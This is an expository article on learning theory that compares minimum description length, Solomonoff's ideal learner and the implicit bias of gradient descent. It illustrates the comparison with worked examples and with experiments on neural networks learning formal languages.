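All of these datasets were small and artificial, because the search slows down quickly as the data grow. What counts as data also matters. Rasin and colleagues acknowledge that a learner hearing English words in isolation might treat "pit" as "spit" with an optional s left out. They expect the surrounding words and situations to prevent this, but the learner would then have to describe much more than pronunciation.

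### An ideal learner

These learners compare grammars of one kind. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner that considers every computer program that could have produced the data. It predicts what comes next from a weighted sum of all these programs instead of choosing one. A program l bits long gets a weight of 2^(−l), the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit.

Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, used this learner to challenge the idea that nobody could learn a language from examples alone. That idea drew support from a theorem E. Mark Gold published in 1967. Gold's learner receives only grammatical sentences and must eventually settle on exactly the right language. If the candidates include all finite languages and at least one infinite language, no learner can succeed on every candidate.

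Katzir explains the proof using a series of ever larger languages and the infinite language that combines them all. Someone presents sentences from the smallest language until the learner guesses it, then sentences from the next language until the learner guesses that one, and so on. All the sentences belong to the infinite language, but the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on that language.

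Chater and Vitányi assumed instead that sentences come from a partly random computational process that is unaffected by the learner's guesses. They also required the learner to predict the next input with approximately the right probabilities, not to identify the language exactly. Solomonoff had proved in 1978 that his learner's predictions become accurate with high probability. Chater and Vitányi showed that such a learner can also learn to judge which sentences are grammatical and to produce language that is, with high probability, indistinguishable from what it has heard.

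This works because of the weights. If the true process corresponds to a program of k bits, that program has a weight of 2^(−k), so the weighted sum gives the data at least 2^(−k) times the probability that the true program gives them. The learner therefore needs at most k more bits to encode the data than someone who knew the true program from the start, no matter how much data arrive. If k were 30, the excess over a million sentences would average at most 0.00003 bits a sentence. A learner that kept giving high probability to sentences nobody says would exceed this limit, because it would give too little to the sentences people do say. The absence of a construction therefore becomes evidence against it, even if nobody corrects the learner.

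Although this result assumes very little about language, it assumes a great deal about the learner, which is allowed unlimited data. The result about grammaticality also assumes that the data contain no errors. Chater and Vitányi do not claim to have shown that children can learn language this way, and they leave open how fast learning would be. Their work is a reply to the claim that no amount of examples could ever be enough. Katzir cautions that positive results of this kind can depend on assumptions about the probabilities of sentences. If a learner must succeed with probability one under any distribution, Gold's limits apply again.

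### Simple in which language?

The length of a hypothesis depends on the language it is written in, as with Chomsky's parentheses. Goodman illustrated the difficulty with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every green emerald examined before that date is also grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the observations equally well, but they disagree about emeralds that nobody has examined by then.

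The grue hypothesis looks more complicated because its definition mentions a date. But another language could have "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, where "bleen" is "grue" with the colours swapped. Its speakers would have to mention the date to define "green", as grue for things examined before it and bleen for everything else. Which hypothesis is shorter therefore depends on the language.

According to Barrios's *Simple Is Not Easy*, the philosopher Peter Ludlow makes the more general objection that whenever one measure ranks a theory as simpler than its rival, someone can devise another measure that reverses the ranking. He exempts measures defined within a single precise theory, such as the ones early generative linguists used to rank grammars. This exemption would seem to cover MDL with a fixed code, but it does not help anyone choose the code.

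The invariance theorem provides a partial answer. A universal programming language can express any computation, so a programmer can use one such language to write an interpreter for another. If the interpreter takes c bits, anything that takes k bits to describe in the interpreted language takes at most k + c bits in the language the interpreter is written in. c depends on the two languages but not on what they describe. Chater and Vitányi can therefore prove that their learner eventually succeeds without assuming any theory of how people represent language.

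But the theorem places no upper limit on c. Someone could design a universal language in which a favourite hypothesis takes one bit and every other description begins with a million zeros. Enough data can overcome this handicap if the hypotheses fit the data differently. The recursive grammar in the worked example saves 5.9 bits a string, so it would make up an extra 1,000 bits in about 169 strings and a million in about 169,000. Chater and Vitányi accept that the amount of data needed for learning depends on the representation.

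Data collected before the date in Goodman's example do not help the learner choose between the two hypotheses, because both give the same probability to every observation until then. The learner will therefore predict with whichever is shorter in its language. The same is true of the line and the cubic in the reward-model example as long as people judge only short answers.

Chomsky replied that this dependence lets linguists find out how learners represent language, and Katzir has turned it into a test. Suppose two theories describe adult speech equally well. Researchers could pair each theory with the same MDL learner and run both on realistic samples of speech to children. Because the theories describe grammars differently, the learners might acquire patterns in different orders. For example, one might first learn the puff of air at the start of "pat", and the other that the vowel is longer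 in "tab" than in "tap". The theory whose learner better matched the order in which children acquire these patterns would gain support.

Linguists have begun to use MDL to compare theories. *A conditional learnability argument for constraints on underlying representations* (Rasin and Katzir, 2020) uses it to examine whether phonology needs constraints on the stored forms of words. *Evaluating syntactic proposals using minimalist grammars and minimum description length* (Ermolaeva, 2023) uses a related measure to compare analyses of sentence structure.

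Chomsky's reply works well for the study of people, who already represent language in some way that researchers can try to discover. It is less useful to someone designing a new learner, who has to choose a representation. A designer who wants the learner to generalise as people do could try to copy the human representation, but would first need to know what it is.

### Ranking and searching

No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly. Confirming that a program is the shortest that produces the data requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs may still be running, and no general method can determine whether a running program will ever finish. Chater and Vitányi accept that their ideal learner performs calculations that no computer could.

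To fix this, Katzir considers only a limited class of grammars, for which a computer can always calculate the total length. It can then rank any two of them, but there may still be far too many to check one by one. Rasin and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random grammars and, over many generations, favours those with low totals, combines them in pairs and makes random changes. This method can miss the best grammar, but Rasin and colleagues reply that they are proposing a way to rank grammars and make no claim about how children search for them.

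Ranking grammars and searching for them are separate problems. We can work out which of two grammars has the smaller total without knowing how a child would arrive at either one. Chomsky relied on this separation in 1957 when he argued that linguistic theory should aim for an evaluation procedure rather than a discovery procedure. But a learner's predictions depend on the grammar it ends up with, which depends on the search as well as the ranking.

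One of Rasin and colleagues' tests shows how large the effect can be. They removed five of the 250 English words at random. A list of the remaining 245 then encoded each word in slightly fewer bits than the grammar of stems and endings, which still allowed all 250. The list itself took many more bits to state, so its total was smaller only if each word was counted more than 1,039 times. Even when they counted each word 10,000 or 100,000 times, the learner still returned the stems and endings.

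MDL ranked the list above this grammar. Most linguists would prefer the grammar, since people who know "control" and the ending "-er" can form "controller" without having heard it. Rasin and colleagues mention that a learner could count each distinct word only once, which would keep the list from winning here, but they did not explore this. In these two tests the learner generalised to the missing words only because its search failed to find the grammar that MDL ranked higher.

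## Can training choose without a stated criterion?

Rasin and colleagues' learner had a stated ranking of grammars, but its search sometimes determined which grammar it returned. Neural networks can learn by search without any stated ranking. Their objective may measure only fit, and many settings of the weights may fit equally well, but gradient descent still ends at one of them.

Two weights are enough to show how. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has inputs (1, 2) and an output of 5. Every pair of weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly. The squared error is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², and its gradient is

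2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) × (1, 2).

Each update during training is a different multiple of (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.05, the weights move to (0.5, 1) and then (0.75, 1.5), and each step halves the remaining distance to the point (1, 2). Starting from (3, 0), they move in the same direction and approach (3.4, 0.8).

Of all the weights that fit, (1, 2) has the smallest norm (the smallest sum of squares), so ridge regression with a vanishing penalty gives the same answer as gradient descent from zero here too. The other solution, (3.4, 0.8), is the fitting point closest to (3, 0). *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains that gradient descent in linear regression ends at the perfect fit nearest to where it started. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023) derives the case that starts from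 zero. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the weights can move only in directions that those inputs span. From zero, they can reach only one perfect fit, the one with the smallest norm.

The starting point therefore determines whatever the data do not. The input (2, −1) is at right angles to the training input, so training does not change the model's prediction for it. The prediction stays at 0 for a model that starts at (0, 0) and at 6 for one that starts at (3, 0).

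The update rule also affects which fit training reaches. Coordinate descent changes one weight at a time, here the one along which the error falls fastest. From (0, 0) it changes only w₂ and ends at (0, 2.5), the fit whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values. For a new input of (1, 0), the three procedures predict 1, 3.4 and 0.

Rewriting the model can change the answer even when the model can still express exactly the same functions. Suppose each weight w is now u² − v², where u and v both start at α, so w₁ and w₂ still start at zero. Because u and v change at a rate proportional to their own size, a weight with a slight lead gets further ahead. The solution that Gerbelot and colleagues derive gives final weights of 2α² sinh(z) and 2α² sinh(2z), where z is chosen so that the weights fit the data. When α is 1, the weights are about (0.92, 2.04), close to the smallest-norm solution.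 When α is 0.01, they are about (0.016, 2.49), close to the answer from coordinate descent.

This difference can determine whether a model learns anything useful. Gerbelot and colleagues describe a regression with 100 noisy examples and 1,000 weights, only five of which should differ from zero. The model predicted well when α was small, but when α was large it fitted the examples and predicted badly.

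### Classifiers and matrices

In classification, gradient descent can settle on the boundary with the widest margin wherever it starts. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. For instance, many straight boundaries through the origin separate a "yes" example at (1, 3) from a "no" example at (−3, −1). A vertical one has a margin of 1. The diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 0 is 2.83 units from both examples, which is the widest margin of any boundary through the origin.

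Classifiers usually learn by minimising the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)) for each example, where m is the score in favour of the correct label. (Fitting a reward model under the Bradley-Terry model uses the same loss, with m as the difference between two rewards.) The loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights even after the classifier gets every example right. By then the lowest-scoring examples dominate the gradient, since an example with a score of 10 contributes about 7.4 times as much as one with a score of 12. The boundary therefore keeps moving away from the nearest examples. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that if a straight boundary can separate the examples, gradient descent converges to the one with the widest margin.

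However, convergence is slow. According to Vardi, the distance from the widest-margin solution generally shrinks like 1/log T, where T is the number of steps. If it takes a thousand steps to come within a certain distance, it takes about a million to halve that distance. He also cites a proof that the margin on most examples is large enough for good predictions long before training converges.

In matrix completion, the task of filling in missing entries in a table, the answer that training finds can depend heavily on how the model represents the table. Suppose the top row is 1, 2 and the bottom row is 2 and a missing entry. Any number fits. If gradient descent adjusts the entries directly, starting from zero, the missing entry stays at 0 because the error does not depend on it. Now suppose the model represents the table as the product of two 2 × 2 matrices, each of which starts as a small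 multiple of the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere). The product can still be any table, but the missing entry ends close to 4, which makes the bottom row twice the top row. A matrix whose rows are all multiples of a single row has rank one, and training a product from a small start tends to find matrices of low rank.

Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, traced this tendency to the order in which training builds a solution. In their simplest two-layer model, a component of size σ with a target of σ* grows at the rate σ(σ* − σ). Suppose two components start at 0.001, with targets of 12 and 3. When the first reaches half its target, the second has reached only about 0.35% of its own. In a one-layer model, both would be halfway. If a few large components are enough to fit the data, training can stop before the others have grown,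 which leaves a solution with few components. Gissin and colleagues proved that with two layers, components grow in clearly separate stages only if they start exponentially small, while with three or more layers they can start much larger.

### Networks that can fit anything

Much of this research followed an experiment that Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues reported in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. With no change to the training settings, their network fitted the random labels perfectly. In further tests, as they raised the share of random labels toward 100%, the error on new images approached 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

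*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this result rules out the idea that training confines networks to simple rules, as Poole and Mackworth's program was confined to rules joined by "and". A learner confined to simple rules could not fit labels that have no pattern, so its training error would have been high, but the networks' training error was almost zero. The same networks generalise well from true labels, so something must lead them to a good solution when one exists without preventing them from fitting noise.

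Zhang and colleagues found that explicit regularisation, such as a penalty term, could improve performance but was "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalisation. That left the training procedure and the architecture as the main candidate explanations.

A stated criterion would have produced the same pattern. Gerbelot and colleagues point out that an MDL learner can fit any labels if it takes the shortest program consistent with its data. The program is short and predicts well when the labels follow a simple rule, but it has to be long and predicts badly when they are random.

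Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that his soft inductive biases account for such results, and that long-standing mathematics covers them. One of the tools he names is the countable hypothesis bound. Suppose a hypothesis takes b bits to state in a code that somebody fixed before seeing the data. With 99% probability, its error rate on new cases exceeds its error rate on n training cases by at most

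√((b ln 2 + ln 100)/(2n)).

CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images. For a hypothesis of 1,000 bits, the bound is 8.4 percentage points. Listing 50,000 random labels takes about 166,000 bits, which raises the bound to 107 points, so it guarantees nothing. The formula does not include the number of hypotheses the learner could have chosen, so a huge network gets the same bound as a small one if it ends up with an equally short hypothesis.

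This makes the random-label experiment much less mysterious, though Wilson still regards some features of deep learning as distinctive, such as the way networks learn their own representations of data. It does not explain where the preference comes from, because the bound holds for a short hypothesis however the learner arrived at it.

### Does the architecture choose?

Gradient descent might contribute less to generalisation than these derivations suggest. If most of the weight settings that fit the data compute simple functions, almost any method of finding one would generalise.

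A single artificial neuron illustrates the idea. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. Two such inputs allow 16 possible rules. Suppose we draw w₁, w₂ and b independently from the same bell curve, centred on zero. About 55% of draws give "always yes" or "always no", and only about 1.5% give "yes unless both inputs are 1". None gives "yes if exactly one input is 1", because a single neuron cannot express that rule.

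Now suppose the correct answer is "no" for (1, 1), which the neuron has not seen, and "yes" for the other three combinations, which it has. Two rules fit the three examples: "always yes" and "yes unless both inputs are 1". Giving each rule an equal vote would produce a tie, as it did with the 2,048 rules for the news reader. But if someone keeps drawing random weights until a set fits the examples, the result will be "always yes" 95% of the time. This preference for a constant rule arises without gradient descent and without anyone specifying it.

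Chris Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that gradient descent in real networks behaves much like a random draw from the weights that fit the data, and that most of the preference for good solutions comes from something other than gradient descent. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) takes its title from this idea. One weakness of the 2021 argument is that it relies on an approximation for infinitely wide networks.

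Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 with a method called "guess and check". They drew random weights until a network fitted every training example, then compared its accuracy on new cases with that of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. The two kinds of network had similar accuracy when their rescaled training loss was equal. Chiang's group concluded that SGD's own bias was only a secondary effect.

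Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in that comparison. They produced 2,000 small image networks with each method, using 16 training images of handwritten 0s and 7s. When they drew the starting weights evenly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD reached an average accuracy of 83.6% on new images and guess and check reached 82.8%. But weights that large produce very confident scores, so once a network classifies every training image correctly, its loss and gradients are tiny and SGD almost stops changing the weights. With a standard choice of smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guess and check stayed about the same, because multiplying a whole layer by a positive number does not change which class has the higher score.

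Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted every training image, but further training nearly always improved their accuracy on new images.

Even so, random draws did far better than the 50% expected from a coin toss. The architecture must have supplied a good deal of useful bias, and SGD added more. It is hard to know how the two contributions compare on larger tasks, because the number of attempts that guess and check needs grows exponentially with the number of examples. Coin tosses match 16 labels about once in 65,536 attempts and 32 labels about once in 4.3 billion. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images for these comparisons.

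They also varied the width and depth of the networks. Extra width improved SGD but barely affected guess and check, so they attributed the benefit to SGD. Extra depth made guess and check less accurate, while SGD either got worse or stayed the same, so they attributed the harm to the architecture, at least when training data are this scarce.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves results about products of matrices instead. The learner sees some measurements of an unknown low-rank matrix and must infer the rest. As the factors become wider, the entries of a random product behave more and more like independent random numbers. Measurements of some entries then reveal nothing about the others, so guess and check, which draws random factors until their product fits the measurements, does no better than a single draw that ignores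 the data. In a two-layer version of this problem, gradient descent started from small values provably recovers the matrix. So in at least one case, good generalisation depends on the training method.

Depth has the opposite effect. Each random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and multiplying many of them compounds these differences. If every factor stretched one direction twice as much as another, ten factors would stretch it 1,024 times as much. A deep random product is therefore close to rank one. If the unknown matrix also has rank one, guess and check becomes nearly perfect as depth increases. In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements, gradient descent did well at every width with linear and tanh networks. Guess and check improved with depth and got worse with width.

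Alexander and colleagues proved their result about depth only for linear networks and rank-one targets, so it does not contradict Peleg and Hein's findings with images. In the matrix problem, the bias that depth creates happens to be the right one.

An architecture can also have the wrong bias. In *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024) placed two classes on concentric circles in a plane and added many dimensions of noise. A simple fully connected network learned to separate the circles whatever the plane's orientation. ResNet18, a much larger network designed for images, seldom generalised on randomly chosen planes. On planes that did not match its bias, it reduced its training error by relying on the noise.

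Architecture and gradient descent are hard to separate in practice because each affects what the other does. In the matrix-completion example, the missing entry was 0 or 4 depending on whether the model was a single matrix or a product, though both models could express every answer and learned by gradient descent. Gerbelot and colleagues consider architecture the largest influence on implicit bias because it determines how a small step in the weights changes the function. They rank the geometry of the search second, and choices such as starting weights, batch size and step size third. This ranking is a judgement based on a handful of solvable models, and in the image experiment the starting weights alone made a difference of 13 percentage points.

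### Is implicit bias an unwritten criterion?

In linear regression, training can choose without a stated criterion. It picks the fit closest to the starting point, which is a complete rule that anyone could have written down before training. For the model built from differences of squares, Gerbelot and colleagues derive a formula that training minimises, even though the formula is not part of the training procedure. The formula depends on α, but α is fixed before the data arrive.

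For other learners, the question is whether a single ranking of weights or functions, fixed in advance, predicts what training will select on any dataset. The ranking has to be fixed in advance because one could always write a criterion after training that gives the best score to whatever the learner returned, and this would explain nothing. Chomsky's measure m likewise gave each grammar a value that did not depend on what a particular child heard.

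Researchers first hoped to find such a ranking in matrix factorisation. In 2017 Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent from small initial values selects the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm. This norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches different directions. They proved the conjecture in a restricted case, but later work refuted it in general. Razin and Cohen argued in 2020 that no norm could provide this ranking, because training can make the solution grow without bound.

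A 2 × 2 table shows how that can happen. The top row is ?, 1 and the bottom row is 1, 0. Any norm is smallest at some finite value of the missing entry, and the sum of squares is smallest when that entry is 0. Suppose gradient descent again trains a product of two small multiples of the identity matrix, with very small steps. The determinant (the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two) starts positive and stays positive throughout training. Once the off-diagonal entries have reached 1, the missing entry must exceed 100 when the bottom right entry has fallen to 0.01, and 1,000 when it has fallen to 0.001, so the missing entry grows as the fit improves.

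Low rank describes this behaviour better than any norm, since the table gets closer to rank one as the missing entry grows. But every perfect fit has a determinant of −1 and therefore rank two, so a criterion based only on rank could not distinguish between them. Vardi describes the bias as a heuristic for minimising rank and notes that nobody has an explicit formula for it.

Gradient descent with step size η cannot settle at a minimum where the curvature of the error is greater than 2/η, so large steps exclude sharp minima. This limit applies to weights, and the same function can have both sharp and flat minima, so the limit does not by itself determine which functions training avoids. Suppose a model multiplies its input by uv, and its one training example has an input and output of 1. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but the curvature is 4 at the first and about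 200 at the second. With a step size of 0.1, training can settle at the first but not the second.

Gerbelot and colleagues give a more general reason why a criterion may be missing. At each point, the architecture determines how readily the learned function changes in each direction. Their method for finding the criterion works only if these local rates are the second derivatives of a single function, and most possible sets of rates are not. When they are not, it is unclear whether any overall measure of complexity describes the result.

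A single ReLU neuron trained by gradient descent has an inductive bias that no evaluation metric in Chomsky's sense can express. The neuron outputs w·x when that is positive and zero otherwise. Vardi reports a proof that if a fixed function of the weights correctly predicts where gradient descent from zero will end on every dataset, it must give the same value to all nonzero weight vectors, so it cannot rank them.

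An approximate criterion still holds, since the solution's norm is never more than twice the smallest norm among solutions that fit the data. But this guarantee is loose enough that, in the example with two weights, it would allow any prediction between about −2.5 and 4.5 for the input (1, 0).

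## Does an explicit criterion find rules that ordinary training misses?

Neural networks trained on short examples of a rule often fail on longer ones. Gradient descent may have stopped at a flawed network even though a perfect one would have scored better on the training objective. Longer training or a better search could then help. But if the objective gives the flawed network the better score, a better search would only find that network more reliably.

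We can tell these cases apart by building a perfect network by hand and calculating its score. Researchers in Tel Aviv and Paris have done this for several small artificial languages. They compare MDL, which counts the bits needed to state the network and the data, with fit alone and with two common regularisers. The L1 penalty sums the absolute values of the weights, and the L2 penalty sums their squares.

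### A network that counts

In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) tested an LSTM (long short-term memory) network on strings of n a's followed by n b's. The network reads one symbol at a time and carries three numbers forward in memory, one for each hidden unit. In the hand-built version, one of these numbers goes up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b, and the network predicts the end of the string when the count returns to zero. This version passed every test up to n = 1,500, and its design makes it correct for any n.

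Counting this way requires large weights. At every step, an LSTM multiplies its memory by a gate. The gate's value is the sigmoid of a weighted sum, so it is always less than 1. If the sum is 5, the gate is 0.9933, and after 73 steps a stored number has shrunk to 61% of its original value. The hand-built network uses weights of 127 to bring its gates so close to 1 that the stored number barely shrinks.

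Lan and colleagues then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 ways, varying the penalty, the starting weights, the amount of data and the rule for early stopping, among other settings. The best network was trained with no penalty and with early stopping. Its training strings went up to n = 21, and the validation set used to decide when to stop contained every n from 22 to 71. The network had developed a counter, but its count drifted. It handled all strings up to n = 72 and first failed at n = 73, where it began to accept strings with one b too few.

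Its training data was very unlikely to reveal this mistake. The grammar adds another a and b with probability 0.7, so only about one string in 200 billion has an n of 73 or more. On the training strings, the perfect network and the best trained one had the same average loss to three digits. Another network, trained without early stopping, fitted those strings slightly better than the perfect one, but on the test strings it got only 65% of the fully predictable symbols right, compared with 77% for the best trained network.

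### What a weight costs

Lan and colleagues measure a network's length by writing each weight as a fraction. One bit gives the sign, and the numerator and denominator follow in binary, each with a prefix that gives its number of digits. The weight 2/5 takes 13 bits: one for the sign, five for the 2 and seven for the 5.

This fraction code and the L2 penalty can rank weights in opposite orders of simplicity. The code uses 19 bits for a weight of 127 and 57 bits for 0.02234, which is 1117/50,000. But the L2 penalty is about 32 million times larger for 127 than for 0.02234.

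Small weights can therefore carry a lot of information. In principle, the digits of a single number between 0 and 1 could record an entire training set, and neither L1 nor L2 would penalize it much. Lan and colleagues concede that gradient descent would most probably never find such a weight, but they worry that a better search method could score well on the objective by finding one.

Under MDL, the perfect network scored about 3,920 and the best network near the trained one scored about 5,880 (lower is better). L1 and L2 reversed the order. At the weakest L1 setting tested, the scores were 250 for the perfect network's neighbourhood and 16.7 for the trained network's. Changing the strength of the penalty would probably not help, because the network trained without early stopping had a slightly better fit and far smaller weights than the perfect network.

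Lan and colleagues also checked whether the perfect network scored better than networks with similar weights. They moved all its weights in two random directions and scored a grid of 2,601 networks. The perfect network had the best score under MDL, but other networks scored better under L1 and L2.

This second test is weaker evidence than it seems. The hand-built network has round weights, and almost any small random change to them makes them take more bits to write down. Changing a weight from 1 to 1.037, for example, raises the number of bits it needs from 7 to 45. A network with round weights that computed the wrong rule could therefore pass the same test if nearby weights did not fit the data much better. The grid also covers only a flat slice of the space of 108 weights. The comparison with the trained networks is better evidence, though part of their extra length may come from unneeded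 precision that rounding could remove.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect network with a good L1 or L2 score might exist elsewhere. A theoretical result suggests that norms are not always such poor measures of simplicity. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers networks whose weights have a fixed precision and a maximum size. No weight can then hide a long string of digits, and most of the information lies in which weights are not zero. For transformers (the architecture behind current language models) that apply the same layer repeatedly, he proves that the smallest norm needed to compute a function approaches

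K / log₂ K,

in suitable units, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that function. A function with K = 1,000 needs about 100 units and one with K = 1,000,000 needs about 50,000, so for complicated functions the norm gives nearly the same ranking as program length.

This weakens the general case against norms more than it weakens the finding about LSTMs. The formula becomes accurate only as K grows, and a rule for matching a's and b's is very short. Musat also compares the smallest possible network for each function, and training may never find those networks.

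### Starting from random networks

A learner may be unable to find a hand-built network even if that network scores well. Gradient descent cannot minimise this form of MDL, because a slight change in a weight can abruptly change the length of the fraction that encodes it. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, had therefore used a genetic algorithm, as Rasin and colleagues did for grammars. The algorithm of Lan, Geyer and colleagues began with 125,000 random networks without hidden units, and over 25,000 generations it added, removed and altered units, connections and weights.

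The search used 500 strings of a's and b's, with n no higher than 22, and produced a network whose one hidden unit served as a counter. The network was small enough for Lan and colleagues to prove that it gives the right probabilities for every string in the infinite language, to within one part in a million. They also proved that a network trained on the 400 pairs of numbers up to 20 correctly adds binary numbers of any size. They trained ordinary networks in 84 configurations, and the best scored 79.4% on new sums.

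On the a's and b's, the best ordinary network seems to have come much closer, getting 99.8% of the predictable symbols right. But a network that predicted b after every b, and never the end of the string, would also get about 99.8%, because the test strings had about 500 a's on average.

These comparisons changed the search method and the architecture as well as the objective. To isolate the objective, Lan and colleagues reran the genetic algorithm on the a's and b's with four other objectives in place of MDL. Minimising size alone gave a network with no connections. Optimising fit alone gave a network with 126 hidden units and 299 connections, which assigned zero probability to symbols that occurred in the test strings. L1 and L2 regularisation each gave a network with six hidden units. The L1 network needed 0.553 bits per test symbol, about twice the optimum of 0.258, and the L2 network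 made the same zero-probability error as fit alone. Only MDL reached the optimum. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a stated criterion can find a rule, because every objective was tested with the same kind of search and no search started from a perfect network.

The search failed on a harder language, Dyck-2, which consists of correctly nested parentheses and square brackets. A counter is not enough for this language, since the network must store which kind of bracket to close next. Lan and colleagues built a 23-unit network that does this, with an MDL score of 147,804 bits. The genetic algorithm returned a flawed network with a score of 148,497 bits. Lower scores are better, so MDL ranked the two networks correctly and the failure came from the search. Lan and colleagues suggest that a half-built memory of this kind may be useless, in which case the algorithm would have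 no series of small improvements to follow.

### Six languages

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty by putting a perfect network into the starting population. Their experiments therefore test whether an objective keeps a correct solution. They used six languages: a's and b's, a version that adds c's, one kind of nested bracket (Dyck-1), two kinds (Dyck-2), nested sums of 1's, and Toy English. Toy English has sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep" and "dogs chase dogs dogs chase", where the final "dogs chase" describes the dogs just before it.

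The genetic algorithm could change the whole architecture in one experiment but only the weights and biases in another. The table shows how many more bits than the theoretical minimum each final network used to encode the test strings, as a percentage of that minimum. "Fit only" had no penalty, but it limited network size to three times the length of the perfect network.

| Language | What could change | MDL | L1 | L2 | Fit only |
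|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's and b's | architecture and weights | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| a's and b's | weights | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Dyck-1 | architecture and weights | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Dyck-1 | weights | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Dyck-2 | architecture and weights | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Dyck-2 | weights | 0.0 | 2.8 | 11.2 | 19.5 |
| Toy English | architecture and weights | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |
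| Toy English | weights | 0.8 | 12.7 | 39.3 | 38.4 |

On the simplest languages, most of MDL's advantage disappears once the architecture is fixed. A small network designed for counting can memorise little, so the architecture already rules out many of the hypotheses that MDL would reject. On Dyck-2 and Toy English, the networks are larger and MDL still does much better.

Abudy and colleagues conclude that only MDL reliably preserved perfect solutions. Their results for the three counting languages support this only weakly, because MDL searches had produced the perfect networks for those languages. People designed the networks for the other three languages, and MDL replaced all three with much smaller ones when the architecture could change.

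The replacement for Toy English was not perfect, because it gave zero probability to a word that can occur in a grammatical sentence. One such sentence in the training data would have ruled it out. On the roughly 500 training sentences, however, MDL ranked it above the perfect network that Abudy and colleagues supplied. It fitted the sentences about equally well and took 414 bits to state instead of 870, so its MDL score was better by 457 bits. A smaller perfect network might have scored better still. MDL offers no guarantee against ranking a wrong network first when the data are limited, since leaving out a rare case may take fewer bits than describing it.

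Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent starting from perfect weights on the three counting languages. With no penalty, the networks drifted away from the perfect solution, but the gap on test strings grew by no more than about 0.2 percentage points. The L1 and L2 penalties did more damage, raising the gap on Dyck-1 from 0.8% to 5.0% and 4.4%, respectively. Both penalties had a fixed strength of 1, and in most cases they also worsened the fit to the training data, which suggests that they were too strong and that weaker ones might have done less harm.

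The tests for both bracket languages covered every string of up to ten symbols but none longer, so they could not show whether a network handled deep nesting. Although the networks were small, each search used 252 processor cores for up to two days. The gradient-descent experiments finished on a personal computer in under an hour.

### Description length by gradient descent

An MDL objective would be far more useful if gradient descent could minimise it. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) constructed such an objective for transformers in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*. They replace each weight with a probability distribution over possible values, and penalise the difference between that distribution and a prior that many weights share. If a weight's exact value doesn't matter, its distribution can match the prior and add no penalty. The prior combines several bell curves,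 so weights that cluster around a few values also add little. All these penalties change smoothly, so gradient descent can reduce them.

They proved that objectives of this kind have a guarantee like the one for ideal learners. As the transformer's size and depth increase, its lowest possible score comes within a fixed number of bits of the best score achievable with any computable two-part code, whatever the data. The guarantee doesn't ensure that training will reach that lowest score.

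Shaw and colleagues tested this on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. The training set had 100,000 strings of up to 20 digits, and the test strings had 21 to 40 digits. They also wrote a program that solves the task one digit at a time and converted it into the weights of a 42-layer transformer.

Every network in the main comparison fitted the training set perfectly. Starting from random weights, ordinary training reached 56.4% accuracy on the longer strings, where guessing would get about 50%, and the new objective reached 60.4%. Starting from the hand-written solution, the new objective kept accuracy at 100%.

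The objective ranked these solutions correctly. The hand-written solution took about 870 bits to state, and the one that training found from random weights took about 2.8 million. A plain list of the 100,000 answers would take at most 100,000 bits, so the trained solution was about 28 times as long as the list, even though training was minimising this length.

Shaw and colleagues had used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. When they switched to plain stochastic gradient descent, the network did no better, failing to fit even the training data and getting 49.6% on longer strings. They then tried a two-layer network that only had to copy four binary digits. A hand-built solution had a total length of 99 bits, while the best result of training from random weights was 337 bits. The learned prior had collapsed into a single hump instead of the several narrow ones that let the hand-built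 weights be encoded in few bits. They did not explore every starting point, so a better training setup might still work.

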